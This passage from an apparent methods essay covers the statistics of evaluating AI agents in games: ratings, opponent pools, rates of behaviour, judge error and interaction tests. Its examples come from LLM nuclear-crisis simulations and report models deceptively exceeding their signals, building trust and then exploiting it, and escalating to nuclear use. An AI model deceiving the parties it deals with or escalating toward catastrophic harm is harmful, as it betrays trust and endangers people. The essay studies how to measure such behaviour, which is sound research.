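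Intervals for payoffs can be turned into intervals for α-Rank scores. Suppose each pair plays ten games and the results match the true win rates exactly, at 8–2, 7–3 and 6–4. The 95 percent Wilson interval for every pairing still includes 50 percent, so each agent's α-Rank score could be anything from zero to one.

Voting methods treat each game or task as a voter. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compares nine of them. Several always choose an agent that beats every other agent head to head, if there is one. In a cycle there is no such agent, and the methods can disagree. Ranked pairs accepts results from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle, and ranks Rusher first, Expander second and Defender last. Maximal lotteries, which Lanctot and colleagues prefer, applies the managers' contest to margins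 of victory instead of log-odds. It gives Rusher a probability of one third, Expander one sixth, and Defender, which ranked pairs puts last, one half.

Voting methods require only an order of finish, which helps when scores from different games are not comparable. Lanctot and colleagues tested them on 31,049 seven-player games of Diplomacy between people. Copeland's method, which counts how many opponents each player beats head to head, predicted the order of finish in new games better than Elo. Borda's method, which awards points for each place, did worse than Elo. The researchers left uncertainty about the agents' performance to future work, so users have to add their own error bars.

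### Transitive games that Elo still gets wrong

Bradley–Terry and Elo can fit badly even without a cycle, because they assume that rating leads add up. If A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 ahead of C, then A must be 200 ahead of C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, argue that many games have a consistent order but violate this stronger assumption.

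In their example, the first player beats both others with probability γ, and the second beats the third with probability δ. Both probabilities are above 50 percent, so the order is clear. But if γ is 55 percent and δ is 95 percent, the first player wins 55 percent of its games on average and the second wins 70 percent, so Elo ranks the second player higher. When every pair plays the same number of games, this happens whenever γ is less than (1 + δ)/3. A cautious agent that keeps every game close could have results like the first player's.

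Their alternative gives each player a strength u and a consistency v:

log-odds that i beats j = vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)

In this model, a more consistent player beats weaker opponents more reliably but also loses more reliably to stronger ones. Bertrand and colleagues tested a more general version, which also allows cycles, by hiding 20 percent of the pairings in a wide range of games. On average, it predicted the hidden pairings better than multidimensional Elo did, with fewer parameters. For games that were pure noise, adding parameters only made the overfitting worse.

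They also studied millions of games between people. For chess, the fitted model was fully transitive when they kept only pairs of players with more than 80 games between them. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair. Few tournaments between AI agents have close to 80 games per pair.

### Cycles that arise by chance

If three equally strong agents play an odd number of games per pair, two of the eight equally likely combinations of series winners form a cycle, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. With five such agents, at least one cycle appears 88 percent of the time. Payne's tournament had three agents and six games per pair. If those agents were equally strong, tied series would reduce the chance of a cycle to 8 percent.

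Real cycles are also easy to miss. If Rusher, Expander and Defender play ten games per pair, the series results show their cycle in only 52 percent of tournaments. In another 16 percent, Rusher wins both of its series and looks like the clear champion.

Much larger tournaments can show whether a single ranking fits. Ananda Kumar's card-game tournament had 500 games per pair. In 26 of the 190 pairings among the top 20 agents, the lower-rated agent won by enough for a 95 percent interval to exclude an even match. Luck alone should produce fewer than five such pairings. Fifteen percent of the trios among these agents also formed cycles, but that percentage alone proves little, since equally strong agents would form cycles in 25 percent of trios.

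Cycles may also be most common among agents of middling skill and rarer among the strongest and weakest. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites earlier work that found this pattern, known as a spinning top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in games between people.

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the results differ from a model's predictions by more than luck would explain. For each pairing, the analyst calculates

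(actual wins − expected wins)² / [n × p × (1 − p)]

where n is the number of games and p is the fitted win probability, and then adds up the results. In Payne's tournament, Claude won five games against Gemini when the Bradley–Terry fit expected 4.31, which contributes 0.39. The other two pairings contribute 0.33 each, for a chi-square of about 1.1. The model uses two rating gaps to describe three win rates, which leaves one degree of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.30.

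The ranking model passes the test, but it would often pass even if it were wrong. If the three models had formed a cycle as strong as Rusher's, Expander's and Defender's, a test with six games per pair would have detected it only about 40 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that cycle, we would need about 16 games per pair. For a milder cycle, in which each agent beats the next 60 percent of the time, we would need about 65 games per pair.

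The results could fail the test even if there is no cycle. Agent A's lead over agent C might not equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, or the pairs might have played under different conditions.

### How the pool of opponents changes a rating

In the example, every agent plays one Rusher, one Expander and one Defender, except itself. Suppose the organisers add two more copies of Defender, perhaps because its developer submitted three versions. The win rates in the original table stay the same, and copies win half their games against each other.

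| Method | Original pool (Rusher / Expander / Defender) | Two extra Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 60% / 45% / 45% | 50% / 57.5% / 47.5% |
| Nash equilibrium | 32% / 15% / 53% | 32% / 15% / 53% |
| Maximal lottery | 33% / 17% / 50% | 33% / 17% / 50% |
| α-Rank | 33% / 33% / 33% | 14% / 43% / 43% |

In the last three rows, Defender's figure is the total for all its copies. Expander now has the highest win rate, and therefore the highest Bradley–Terry rating, because it has more chances to beat Defender. Adding four Rushers to the original pool would put Defender first instead. The copies don't affect Nash averaging or maximal lotteries because they split the weight that a single agent would get.

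Adding copies of an agent can distort ratings even when the results contain no cycle. In an example by Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent, and A beats C 90 percent. With one copy of each agent, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a 78 percent chance of beating C. With ten copies of B, Elo gives A only about a 63 percent chance.

Duplicate tasks cause the same problem. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 language models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top model did badly. With 250 copies added, that model had fallen well down the Elo ranking. Even with 500 added, it stayed first under the paper's equilibrium method, which was designed to ignore duplicates. The top model was also the judge, so its original first place may partly reflect a bias toward its own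 answers.

Ignoring copies can be a mistake. If three in five of an agent's real opponents will play like Defender, the pool with three Defenders gives the more relevant answer. An equilibrium method also replaces the user's weights with its own, which can be extreme. When Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight agents on 54 Atari games, only four games received any weight. After they added a human and a random player, four games again received weight, but only one of them was from the original four.

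Real pools can differ as sharply as the invented ones. In Ananda Kumar's experiments, one training recipe had agents play fixed outside opponents more often and copies of themselves less often. The three agents from this recipe that reached the 20-agent playoff finished 16th, 17th and 20th by number of opponents beaten. Yet they did better than the agents from every other recipe against a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. Each recipe had only one training run of each kind, so the cause is uncertain, but the playoff ranking was clearly a poor guide to results outside the playoff.

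### One number or the full table?

The best argument for a single rating is precision. In a balanced round robin among n similar agents, the estimated rating gap between two agents has 2/n the variance of an estimate based only on their direct games. With ten agents and six games per pair, the rating gap is as precise as an estimate from 30 direct games. But if the agents' results don't fit on one scale, some of that precision is false.

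Son, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Arena-Lite*, run a knockout tournament among language models for each prompt and fit a single Bradley–Terry scale to all the matches. The resulting rankings agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena's than did rankings based on comparing each model with one fixed opponent. These results support using direct matches instead of a fixed opponent, but they don't test whether one scale is enough, because Chatbot Arena also uses Bradley–Terry ratings and the paper's simulations assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true.

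A full table of results lets readers check how well a ranking fits, choose their own weights and calculate any of these scores. It takes little space, since even 20 agents have only 190 pairings. Individual entries are noisy in a small tournament, so a rating is still a useful summary. Ananda Kumar recommends reporting a rating, a record of opponents beaten and results against outside opponents, and stating which of them supports any headline claim.

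Overall records can hide evidence against a single ranking. Payne's records of 8–4, 6–6 and 4–8 would be the same if Claude had beaten GPT-5.2 6–0, GPT-5.2 had beaten Gemini 6–0, and Gemini had beaten Claude 4–2. The Bradley–Terry ratings would also be the same, because in a balanced round robin they depend only on total wins. But the goodness-of-fit test would give a chi-square of 11.9 and a p-value of about 0.0006, which is strong evidence against a single scale. We can rule this out only because Payne also published the results of each pairing.

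## How can a disposition such as deception or escalation be estimated from few games?

Wins and losses do not measure a disposition, which is a rate per opportunity:

disposition = times the agent acted this way / times it could have done so

The denominator of a rate, the number of opportunities for the behavior, usually takes more thought than the numerator because it depends partly on the opponents and the rules. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, an agent makes seven decisions in a 7-turn game and forty in a 40-turn game. The agent's own choices also affect the denominator. Payne counted 285 conditional threats, of which GPT-5.2 issued 241, Claude 34 and Gemini ten. A study of whether models carry out their threats would therefore have plenty of data on GPT-5.2 and almost none on Gemini.

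### Per decision, per agent-game or per game

Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning an action with a value of 450 or more on the escalation ladder, in 95 percent of games. A game counts if either side took such an action. One can also use as the unit one agent's part in one game (an agent-game) or an individual decision.

| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 20 of 21 | 95% |
| Agent-games | 32 of 42 | 76% |
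| Decisions | between 32 and 70 of 658 | 5–11% |

The last row is a range because the paper does not give the total. Each of the 32 agent-games must include at least one such decision. Another table lists 28 that came before a game's final turn, and final turns can add at most 42 more.

All three rates can be right at once. A game has about 31 decisions on average. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of nuclear use, 80 percent of games would include it at least once, and a 10 percent chance would raise that to 96 percent. The rate per game is useful for estimating how often a crisis between two such agents turns nuclear, but it describes either agent poorly because it doesn't record one side's restraint when the other escalates.

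The choice of unit also affects comparisons between agents. Per game, Claude crossed the 450 threshold in 12 of 14 agent-games and GPT-5.2 in 9 of 14, so Claude's rate is a third higher. Per decision before the final turn, Claude crossed it in 12 of roughly 176 and GPT-5.2 in 7 of roughly 266, so Claude's rate is 2.6 times as high. Much of the change comes from GPT-5.2's 40-turn game against itself, which added 78 decisions to its denominator and no nuclear use.

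### Events that never happened

All-out strategic nuclear war, the top rung of the ladder, occurred in 0 of 14 agent-games for Claude, 1 of 14 for Gemini and 2 of 14 for GPT-5.2. It is tempting to conclude that Claude will not go that far. But if an agent does something with probability p in each game, it will go n independent games without doing it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. As in the Clopper–Pearson interval, the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval is the value of p that makes this probability 0.025:

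upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 14, the limit is 23 percent. Claude's record is compatible with a strategic attack in almost one game out of four.

A one-sided limit uses 0.05 instead of 0.025. When p is small, this limit is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 games without an event, it gives a limit of 3 percent, and lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 such games. For 14 games it gives 21 percent, slightly above the exact one-sided limit of 19 percent.

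The comparison between models is equally weak. If two strategic attacks are assigned at random to 28 agent-games, 14 for each model, both belong to the same model 48 percent of the time. The p-value for Claude's 0 attacks against GPT-5.2's 2 is therefore 0.48.

The definition of an opportunity matters even more when the behavior was never observed. Payne stresses that no model chose one of the ladder's eight concessions, and no model told its opponent that an accidental escalation was unintended. The table gives the upper limits of two-sided intervals for these rates, using several denominators and assuming independent trials.

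| Event never observed | Opportunities | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude starts a strategic war | 14 agent-games | 23% |
| Claude starts one when there is a deadline | 6 agent-games | 46% |
| A model makes a concession | 658 decisions | 0.6% |
| A model makes one when clearly behind | 108 turns | 3.4% |
| A game contains a concession | 21 games | 16% |
| A model discloses an accident | 44 accidents | 8% |

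The second row matters because all three strategic attacks occurred in games with deadlines, and Claude played only six of those. The limit of 0.6 percent is the least believable, since decisions in the same game resemble one another and a winning side has little reason to concede. The last row excludes two accidents that ended the game and so left no turn for a disclosure.

### Actions the agent did not choose

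GPT-5.2 did not choose either of its two strategic attacks. Whenever a model takes an action at nuclear level (125 or more), the simulation has a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that is one to three rungs higher. The chance rises with the assessed risk of miscalculation, which the models rate in their forecasts, so a model that rates this risk higher is apparently more likely to have an accident. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in another, and the accident rule turned both into strategic war (1,000).

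An online critic of the study objected that accidents only escalate, so they bias the record toward escalation instead of adding neutral noise. The 46 accidents were spread over 18 of the 21 games and caused two of the three strategic attacks. The critic also thought that Claude had simply been luckier than GPT-5.2, and a rough calculation supports this. Payne counts ten times that Claude reached exactly 850, two rungs below strategic war. If 10 percent of such actions have accidents, and jumps of one, two and three rungs are equally likely, there was about an even chance that an accident would push Claude to strategic war at least once.

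Payne explains in the results section, a chart caption and the appendix that accidents produced both of GPT-5.2's attacks and that only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately. Payne even treats GPT-5.2's choice to stop lower as evidence of restraint from training. But elsewhere Payne ignores this distinction, arguing that Claude must have learned its ceiling, "since both Gemini and GPT proved willing to reach 1000", and writing in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic war. Counting only deliberate choices, the record is 0 of 14 each for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 1 of 14 for Gemini, so the tournament provides as much evidence of a ceiling for GPT-5.2 as for Claude.

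The accident rule also affects the evidence on deception. In one of the paper's main examples, GPT-5.2 builds a reputation for restraint, then signals 725 on the last turn and acts at 1,000. The model had chosen 725 and an accident raised its action, so its final signal was accurate. Across the tournament, models exceeded their signals by 50 points or more in about 105 decisions. The paper does not specify whether this count uses the chosen or the final action. If it uses the final action, accidents could account for as many as 46 of the 105, since every accident raises the action by at least 50 points.

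Software can also make agents look more peaceful than they are. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play six roles in a dispute over Greenland. Their simulator recorded a friendly bilateral offer whenever a request to a model failed, which happened in roughly 3 percent of cases in the genuine English-language runs. Adl and Williams excluded games with these failures when counting peaceful American acquisitions of Greenland, but kept them in their main sample.

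A simulator should therefore log the action the agent chose, the action that took effect and the reason for any difference. Researchers can then use the chosen actions to estimate a disposition and the final actions to study how crises unfold. Excluding accidents from the count does not remove all their influence, because the opponent sees only the escalation and may respond to it. When accidents are random, researchers can measure how opponents react to unintended escalation by comparing what follows an accident with what follows similar actions that had none.

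### Errors in labelling behaviour

Researchers also have to decide which actions count as deception or nuclear use, and simple numerical rules can mislabel them. Payne describes actions at 450 and above as the actual use of nuclear weapons, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats, so a side that jumps straight from conventional war to 850 counts as a nuclear user when it has only made a threat. An action also counts as matching its signal if the two are within 50 points, so a leader who announces military exercises (40) and launches a full-scale assault (80) passes as honest. This rule makes agents that stay on the lower rungs look more truthful, because the conventional options are so close together.

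Grouping results by action can also create a pattern. Payne reports that Claude matched its signal in 84 percent of actions below 200 but exceeded it in 60 percent of actions above 500, and interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. But a very high action leaves little room for a higher signal, and a very low action little room for a lower one, so an agent that picked its signals and actions independently at random would show some of the same pattern. Grouping by signal would be more informative because it would show how far an opponent could trust each kind of signal.

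Many behaviours can be scored only by a judge who reads the transcript. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently compared 40 free-form proposals with the answers that the same models usually gave to multiple-choice versions of the questions. Both experts saw a match in 20 cases, and at least one did in 28, so the match rate is 50 percent if both must see a match and 70 percent if one is enough. The experts agreed on 80 percent of the cases, but they would have agreed on about half by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is about 0.58 if both saw matches equally often.

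Model judges disagree for similar reasons. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros had two models code about 3,200 explanations of moves in the prisoner's dilemma. The models disagreed in 424 cases about whether a player was modelling its opponent. Google's model coded an explanation as modelling only if it gave an explicit theory of the opponent's strategy, while Anthropic's did so for any reasoning based on the opponent's past moves. Coding more explanations would not have resolved the disagreement, because the two models were using different definitions.

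If the judge's error rates are known, one can correct for them. Let sensitivity be the share of deceptive statements that the judge flags, and specificity the share of honest statements that it passes. If the true rate of deception is θ, the judge flags

flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

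Suppose a judge with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity flags 20 percent of an agent's statements. The corrected rate is 0.10/0.70, or 14 percent. For rare behaviour the correction is much larger. If only 2 percent of statements were deceptive, this judge would flag 11 percent, and most of the flags would be false.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set labelled by both humans and the judge, then including the uncertainty from that set in the interval. Uncertainty from the calibration set can widen the interval more than the limited number of statements does. With 300 independent statements, a raw flagged rate of 20 percent has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Correcting the rate for the judge's errors raises the standard error to 3.3 points if the error rates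 are known exactly, and to 6.3 points if they are estimated from 50 deceptive and 50 honest examples. In the latter case, the 95 percent interval for the corrected rate runs from about 2 to 27 percent.

A judge may also classify one agent more accurately than another. Suppose two agents both deceive 14 percent of the time, but the second has a theatrical style that lowers the judge's specificity from 90 to 85 percent. Correcting both with the judge's error rates for the first agent would give estimates of 14 and 20 percent, a false difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing calibration data between models without justification, and notes that even modest leftover bias can reverse a close comparison.

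### The same agent against different opponents

An agent's behaviour depends on who it faces. In Payne's alliance scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached 850 on the ladder and ended after 16 turns, while GPT-5.2's game against itself never went above 125 in 40 turns. A simple model divides agent i's rate of escalation against opponent j into four parts:

rate(i, j) = overall average + effect of i + effect of j + effect of the pairing

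The second term is the closest to a disposition. The third reflects how much the opponent provokes escalation from every agent it plays, and the last reflects any effect specific to that pairing. Each pair has to play the same scenario several times to separate the pairing effect from luck. The alliance comparison has only one game per pairing, so it can't separate them.

Conditional rates help because they compare agents in the same situation. Payne and Alloui-Cros used the roughly 32,000 prisoner's dilemma choices in their study to calculate how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The results below come from a tournament in which each match had a 10 percent chance of ending after every round.

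| Situation | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperates | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 88% | 85% |
| After both cooperated | 99% | 99% |
| After the opponent exploited it | 16% | 3% |
| After it exploited the opponent | 33% | 20% |
| After both defected | 9% | 8% |

The overall rates were nearly the same, but the OpenAI model was about five times as likely to cooperate after being exploited. These conditional rates are the best part of the study's design because they measure what a model does when given an opportunity, instead of how often the opportunity arose.

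These rates still depend on the opponents. In another tournament with the same 10 percent chance of ending, the players were three language models, a program that infers its opponent's strategy, and a random player. The OpenAI model cooperated 47 percent of the time after being exploited in that tournament. One previous round is too little history to make the situations equivalent.

A large number of decisions can also include very few of the kind needed to estimate a particular rate. When matches had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, the OpenAI model made only 194 decisions before the tournament's evolutionary rules eliminated it. It cooperated after being exploited 16.7 percent of the time, apparently in one case out of six, which gives an exact 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 64 percent. Two of its four conditional rates are missing because no match continued after it had defected.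 And since Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, the thousands of decisions within a tournament can't be used to estimate how much the results would vary between runs.

### Larger crisis studies

Jensen and colleagues tested models without an opponent. They wrote 76 nuclear escalation scenarios, varied which country the model was advising and how the prompt framed the stakes, and asked eight models every question five times. Including questions on three other areas of nuclear policy, they collected about 380,000 responses. Every model faced the same questions, so none had more opportunities to escalate than another. They averaged the responses within each scenario before comparing models, so repeated answers were not counted as separate scenarios.

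The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of escalation responses, and actual use in less than 2 percent. GPT-5.2 was also in Payne's study, where it crossed the 450 threshold in 9 of 14 agent-games. The results are compatible because the first study measures the rate per recommendation, while Payne's figure is the chance of at least one such act during a long contest against an opponent that may also be escalating.

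All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, so one answer is weak evidence of a model's disposition. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 78 percent of nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. The models could still have dispositions, because even an agent with a constant 20 percent chance of choosing a nuclear option would give five nuclear or five non-nuclear answers only a third of the time.

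Adl and Williams kept the opponents and tried to infer the models' preferences. Their archive contains 3,604 completed five-round games and 108,120 actions. They scored each of eight possible actions on material gain, reciprocity, inequality, violation of norms and broken commitments. They assumed that a model chooses an action with probability proportional to e^u, where u is a weighted sum of those scores, and looked for the weights that made the model's choices most probable. If the assumption holds, the five weights summarise thousands of choices and might predict behaviour in new situations.

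The fitted weights are less certain than their narrow intervals suggest. When Adl and Williams tested the method on simulated data with known weights, the estimates were off by 56 to 106 percent of the range of true values. They therefore treat the signs and rank order of the weights as the main results. Some estimates hit the largest value the software allowed, so their bootstrap intervals have zero width, as they do for an agent that wins every game. The bootstrap also resampled single actions, although a model's five actions in the same game are unlikely to be independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between those actions, the intervals would be only about 58 percent as wide as they should be.

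Adl and Williams classify 317 of the 2,572 English-language games as output from a mock program used in place of real calls to the models. The number of actions in their main English sample shows that it includes these games. Having many observations does not resolve doubts about whether the models produced them.

### What would count as a consistent personality?

Payne describes Claude as a calculating hawk, GPT-5.2 as Jekyll and Hyde and Gemini as a madman, but notes that these personalities depend heavily on context. A label like this is a prediction about games that nobody has played yet. Jensen and colleagues offer a useful minimum standard. They attribute a pattern to a model only if it persists across changes that should not matter, such as asking again or reordering the options. A personality should also carry over to new opponents and scenarios, at least enough that the agents' ranking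 on a trait stays roughly the same.

One can express this as a reliability, the share of the variation in agents' observed rates that comes from stable differences between them. If each agent plays k games in each of S scenarios, then

reliability = σ_a² / [σ_a² + σ_s²/S + σ_e²/(S × k)]

where σ_a is the standard deviation of the agents' long-run rates, σ_s measures how much each agent's rate shifts in its own way from scenario to scenario, and σ_e is the luck in a single game. Suppose these are 10, 20 and 45 percentage points.

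| Design for each agent | Games | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 scenarios, 2 games each | 14 | 0.33 |
| 7 scenarios, 20 games each | 140 | 0.58 |
| 50 scenarios, 2 games each | 100 | 0.78 |

With 14 games per agent, two thirds of the apparent differences in personality would be noise or quirks of the scenarios. As with win rates, new scenarios help more than extra games in the old ones.

The prisoner's dilemma results partly meet this standard. OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in all seven tournaments, and a sign test that counts each tournament once gives a p-value of 0.016. This order was stable even though the models' versions and opponents changed, but the Google models' cooperation rate varied from 2 to 93 percent.

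The nuclear thresholds in Payne's tournament provide much weaker evidence. Exact tests of whether all three models have the same rate per agent-game give p-values of 0.54 for crossing 450 and 0.22 for reaching 850. The best-supported difference is in how often the models' actions matched their signals, which was 50 percent of decisions for Gemini and 72 percent for Claude. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between decisions in the same game, the 95 percent interval for this gap runs from about 1 to 43 percentage points. Gemini was probably less predictable in these games, but the gap could be trivial or very large, and it is unclear how much of it came from accidents.

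## How can one tell whether an agent behaves differently under different conditions?

In the nuclear crisis games, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5.2 in all three open-ended games and lost all three that had a deadline. Payne draws the safety lesson that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerously aggressive in another. That may well be true, but the head-to-head evidence for it comes from only six games.

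### A difference of differences

An interaction effect is a difference between agents that changes from one condition to another. Payne's figures for the average level of each model's actions on the escalation ladder show one.

| Model | Open-ended | Deadline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | +11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | +122 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | −3 |

The main effect of a deadline is the average change across the three models, about 43 points. The interaction between GPT-5.2 and Claude is the difference between their changes, 122 − 11, or 111 points. Comparing the two models within each condition gives the same answer, because GPT-5.2 was 109 points below Claude without a deadline and 2 points above it with one.

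For behaviour that either happens or doesn't, such as nuclear use in a game, analysts usually fit a logistic model, which works with the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of nuclear use = a + b × G + c × D + d × G × D

Here G is 1 for GPT-5.2 and 0 for Claude, and D is 1 if the game has a deadline and 0 if it doesn't. Claude's log-odds without a deadline are a, the gap between the two models without a deadline is b, and the effect of a deadline on Claude is c. The interaction, d, is the extra effect of a deadline on GPT-5.2. If d is zero, a deadline shifts both models' log-odds equally.

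Wins need fewer terms. A deadline can't make Claude and GPT-5.2 both win more often against each other, so any effect on their results is already an interaction:

log-odds that Claude beats GPT-5.2 = s + d × D

With records of 3–0 and 0–3, the best-fitting d is infinite, for the same reason that an unbeaten agent's rating is. An exact test avoids this problem.

### Testing the reversal

Fisher's exact test starts from the assumption that deadlines make no difference. Claude won three of its six games against GPT-5.2. Under this assumption, each of the 20 possible sets of three games was equally likely to be the three Claude won. The test then counts how many of the 20 sets put each number of wins in the open-ended games.

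| Claude's open-ended wins | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9 | 45% |
| 1 | 9 | 45% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the real one, in either direction, which here is 2/20, or 0.10. No split of six games could have been more lopsided, so this series could not have produced a significant result. With four games in each condition, a complete reversal would have given a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03.

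The result also depends on a single game. A footnote in Payne's paper describes Claude beating GPT-5.2 in a standoff game with a deadline, but the results tables show no such win. The footnote is probably a mistake, but if it were right, the records would be 3–0 and 1–2, and the p-value would rise to 0.40.

Each model's overall record seems to give slightly stronger evidence of a difference. GPT-5.2 went 0–4 in open-ended games and 6–2 with deadlines. There are 495 ways to choose which four of its twelve games were open-ended. In 15 of them all four are losses, and in another 15 all four are wins, so the p-value is 30/495, or 0.06. Claude's records of 6–0 and 2–4 give 56/924, which is also 0.06.

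These two results aren't independent, because both include the same six games. Three of GPT-5.2's four open-ended losses are also three of Claude's six open-ended wins. Without those games, only the games against Gemini remain. Claude's record is 3–0 in the open-ended games and 2–1 in the others, and GPT-5.2's is 0–1 and 3–2. Each comparison has a p-value of 1.

The mix of opponents in the overall records also differs between conditions. GPT-5.2 faced Claude in three of its four open-ended games but in only three of its eight games with deadlines. If Claude is the tougher opponent, GPT-5.2 would tend to do worse in open-ended games even if deadlines had no effect. A stratified test avoids this problem by reshuffling results only among games against the same opponent. Under this reshuffling, the chance that GPT-5.2 loses every open-ended game is 1/20 × 1/2, or 1/40, and the two-sided p-value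 is 0.05. Claude's p-value is also 0.05.

So the fairest test of either model's record lands exactly on the usual threshold. But these comparisons attract attention because they look striking, and a test that asks whether deadlines changed the results of any of the three pairings gives 0.10. (Testing several comparisons and picking the best calls for a stricter threshold, which the next section covers.)

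GPT-5.2's behaviour provides better evidence than its results. It crossed the 450 threshold in one of six open-ended agent-games and in all eight with deadlines, for a p-value of 0.003. Two of the six open-ended agent-games come from a single game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Without that game, the counts are one of four and eight of eight, and the p-value is 0.02. GPT-5.2 very probably escalated further in the games with deadlines, but it is harder to establish why.

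### Deadlines or scenarios?

More games of the same kind would reduce sampling error but would not remove confounding, which occurs when the conditions differ in some other way that could produce the same result. In Payne's tournament, no scenario appeared both with and without a deadline. The scenario prompts for the open-ended games do not mention nuclear weapons. In the first-strike scenario, which has a deadline, Payne tells the models that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". The regime-survival prompt ends with the advice that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. In the standoff, one side learns that it is weaker in conventional forces and must rely on nuclear deterrence. A model could escalate further in these scenarios because of the prompt, even if the deadline had no effect.

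Payne also labels the open-ended games v11 and the games with deadlines v12. If anything else in the simulation changed between those versions, its effect would also be mixed with the effect of the deadlines.

Payne argues that each model behaved consistently across scenarios, so the shift probably came from the time limit and not from the quirks of one story. The results give this some support. GPT-5.2 lost in all three open-ended scenarios and won at least once in each of the four with deadlines, so no single odd scenario can explain the pattern. The resource race is especially useful evidence because its prompt sets a deadline without mentioning nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 reached between 450 and 725 in its two games there and won both. On the final turn of one, its stated reasoning was that it was behind and that "there is no future turn to recover".

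But consistency can't rule out that something else the scenarios with deadlines share, such as higher stakes, explains the difference. Each of those scenarios also supplied only two GPT-5.2 games. Because the claim is about deadlines in general, the natural unit of analysis is the scenario. There are 35 ways to choose which three of seven scenarios have no deadline. If Payne had chosen them at random, and every scenario had then favoured the expected model, the p-value would be 1/35, or 0.03. But Payne did not assign the deadlines at random, and not every scenario favoured the expected model, because GPT-5.2 won only one of its two games in each of the first-strike and regime-survival scenarios.

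Payne mentions a more direct comparison in an appendix. In early rounds without enforced deadlines, GPT-5.2 reportedly de-escalated even in the first-strike scenario. That would be very good evidence for Payne's interpretation, since it holds the scenario fixed. But the paper gives no counts for these games, and its list of open-ended scenarios doesn't include the first-strike scenario.

A crossed design would settle the matter by running every scenario in two versions, identical except that one announces a deadline. To keep the games equally long, the software could stop both versions after the same number of turns but tell the models about the limit in only one. With seven scenarios, two versions, three pairs of models and both seat assignments, one full round takes 84 games, four times as many as Payne ran. Each pair would play 14 games in each condition. If Claude went 11–3 against GPT-5.2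 without deadlines and 3–11 with them, the p-value would be 0.007. More importantly, anything else in the story would affect both conditions equally.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses this approach in a much simpler game. In each period, two copies of the same model choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. A model does best by attacking a peaceful opponent, but mutual peace is better than mutual attack. Every game lasts at most ten periods, which the models don't know in the baseline. Each of three treatments changes one feature of the baseline: the models learn that there are exactly ten periods, they can send each other public messages, or a third agent joins. Each of four models played 20 games under each of the four sets of rules, 320 in total.

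The table shows the share of games that ended in war. Each model's rates follow from the averages and changes that Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Baseline | Known end | Messages | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 100% | 30% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 100% | 0% | 30% |

Sonnet went from no wars in 20 games to wars in all 20 when the end point was known. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about one in 69 billion, so a known end point can completely reverse a model's behaviour. This makes Payne's claim more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the details. The Anthropic model changed most in Chupilkin's games, while OpenAI's changed most in Payne's tournament. Payne also describes last-minute gambles, but 60 of the 80 wars in Chupilkin's games with a known end began in the first period. Many models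 reasoned backwards from the final period and concluded that they should attack at once.

Chupilkin's regression estimates the effect of a known end at 35 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.5. The regression has no interaction terms, so this estimate is an average of the four models' increases of 5, 10, 25 and 100 points, and it describes none of the models well.

An interaction can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Messages reduced the war rate by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and by 5 points for GPT-5. The difference is 40 points, with a rough 95 percent interval of 8 to 72, which is fairly good evidence that messages affect the two models differently. In log-odds, the reductions are 1.95 and 0.75, and the interval for the difference runs from about −1.7 to 4.0, so the same 80 games provide almost no evidence of an interaction on that scale.

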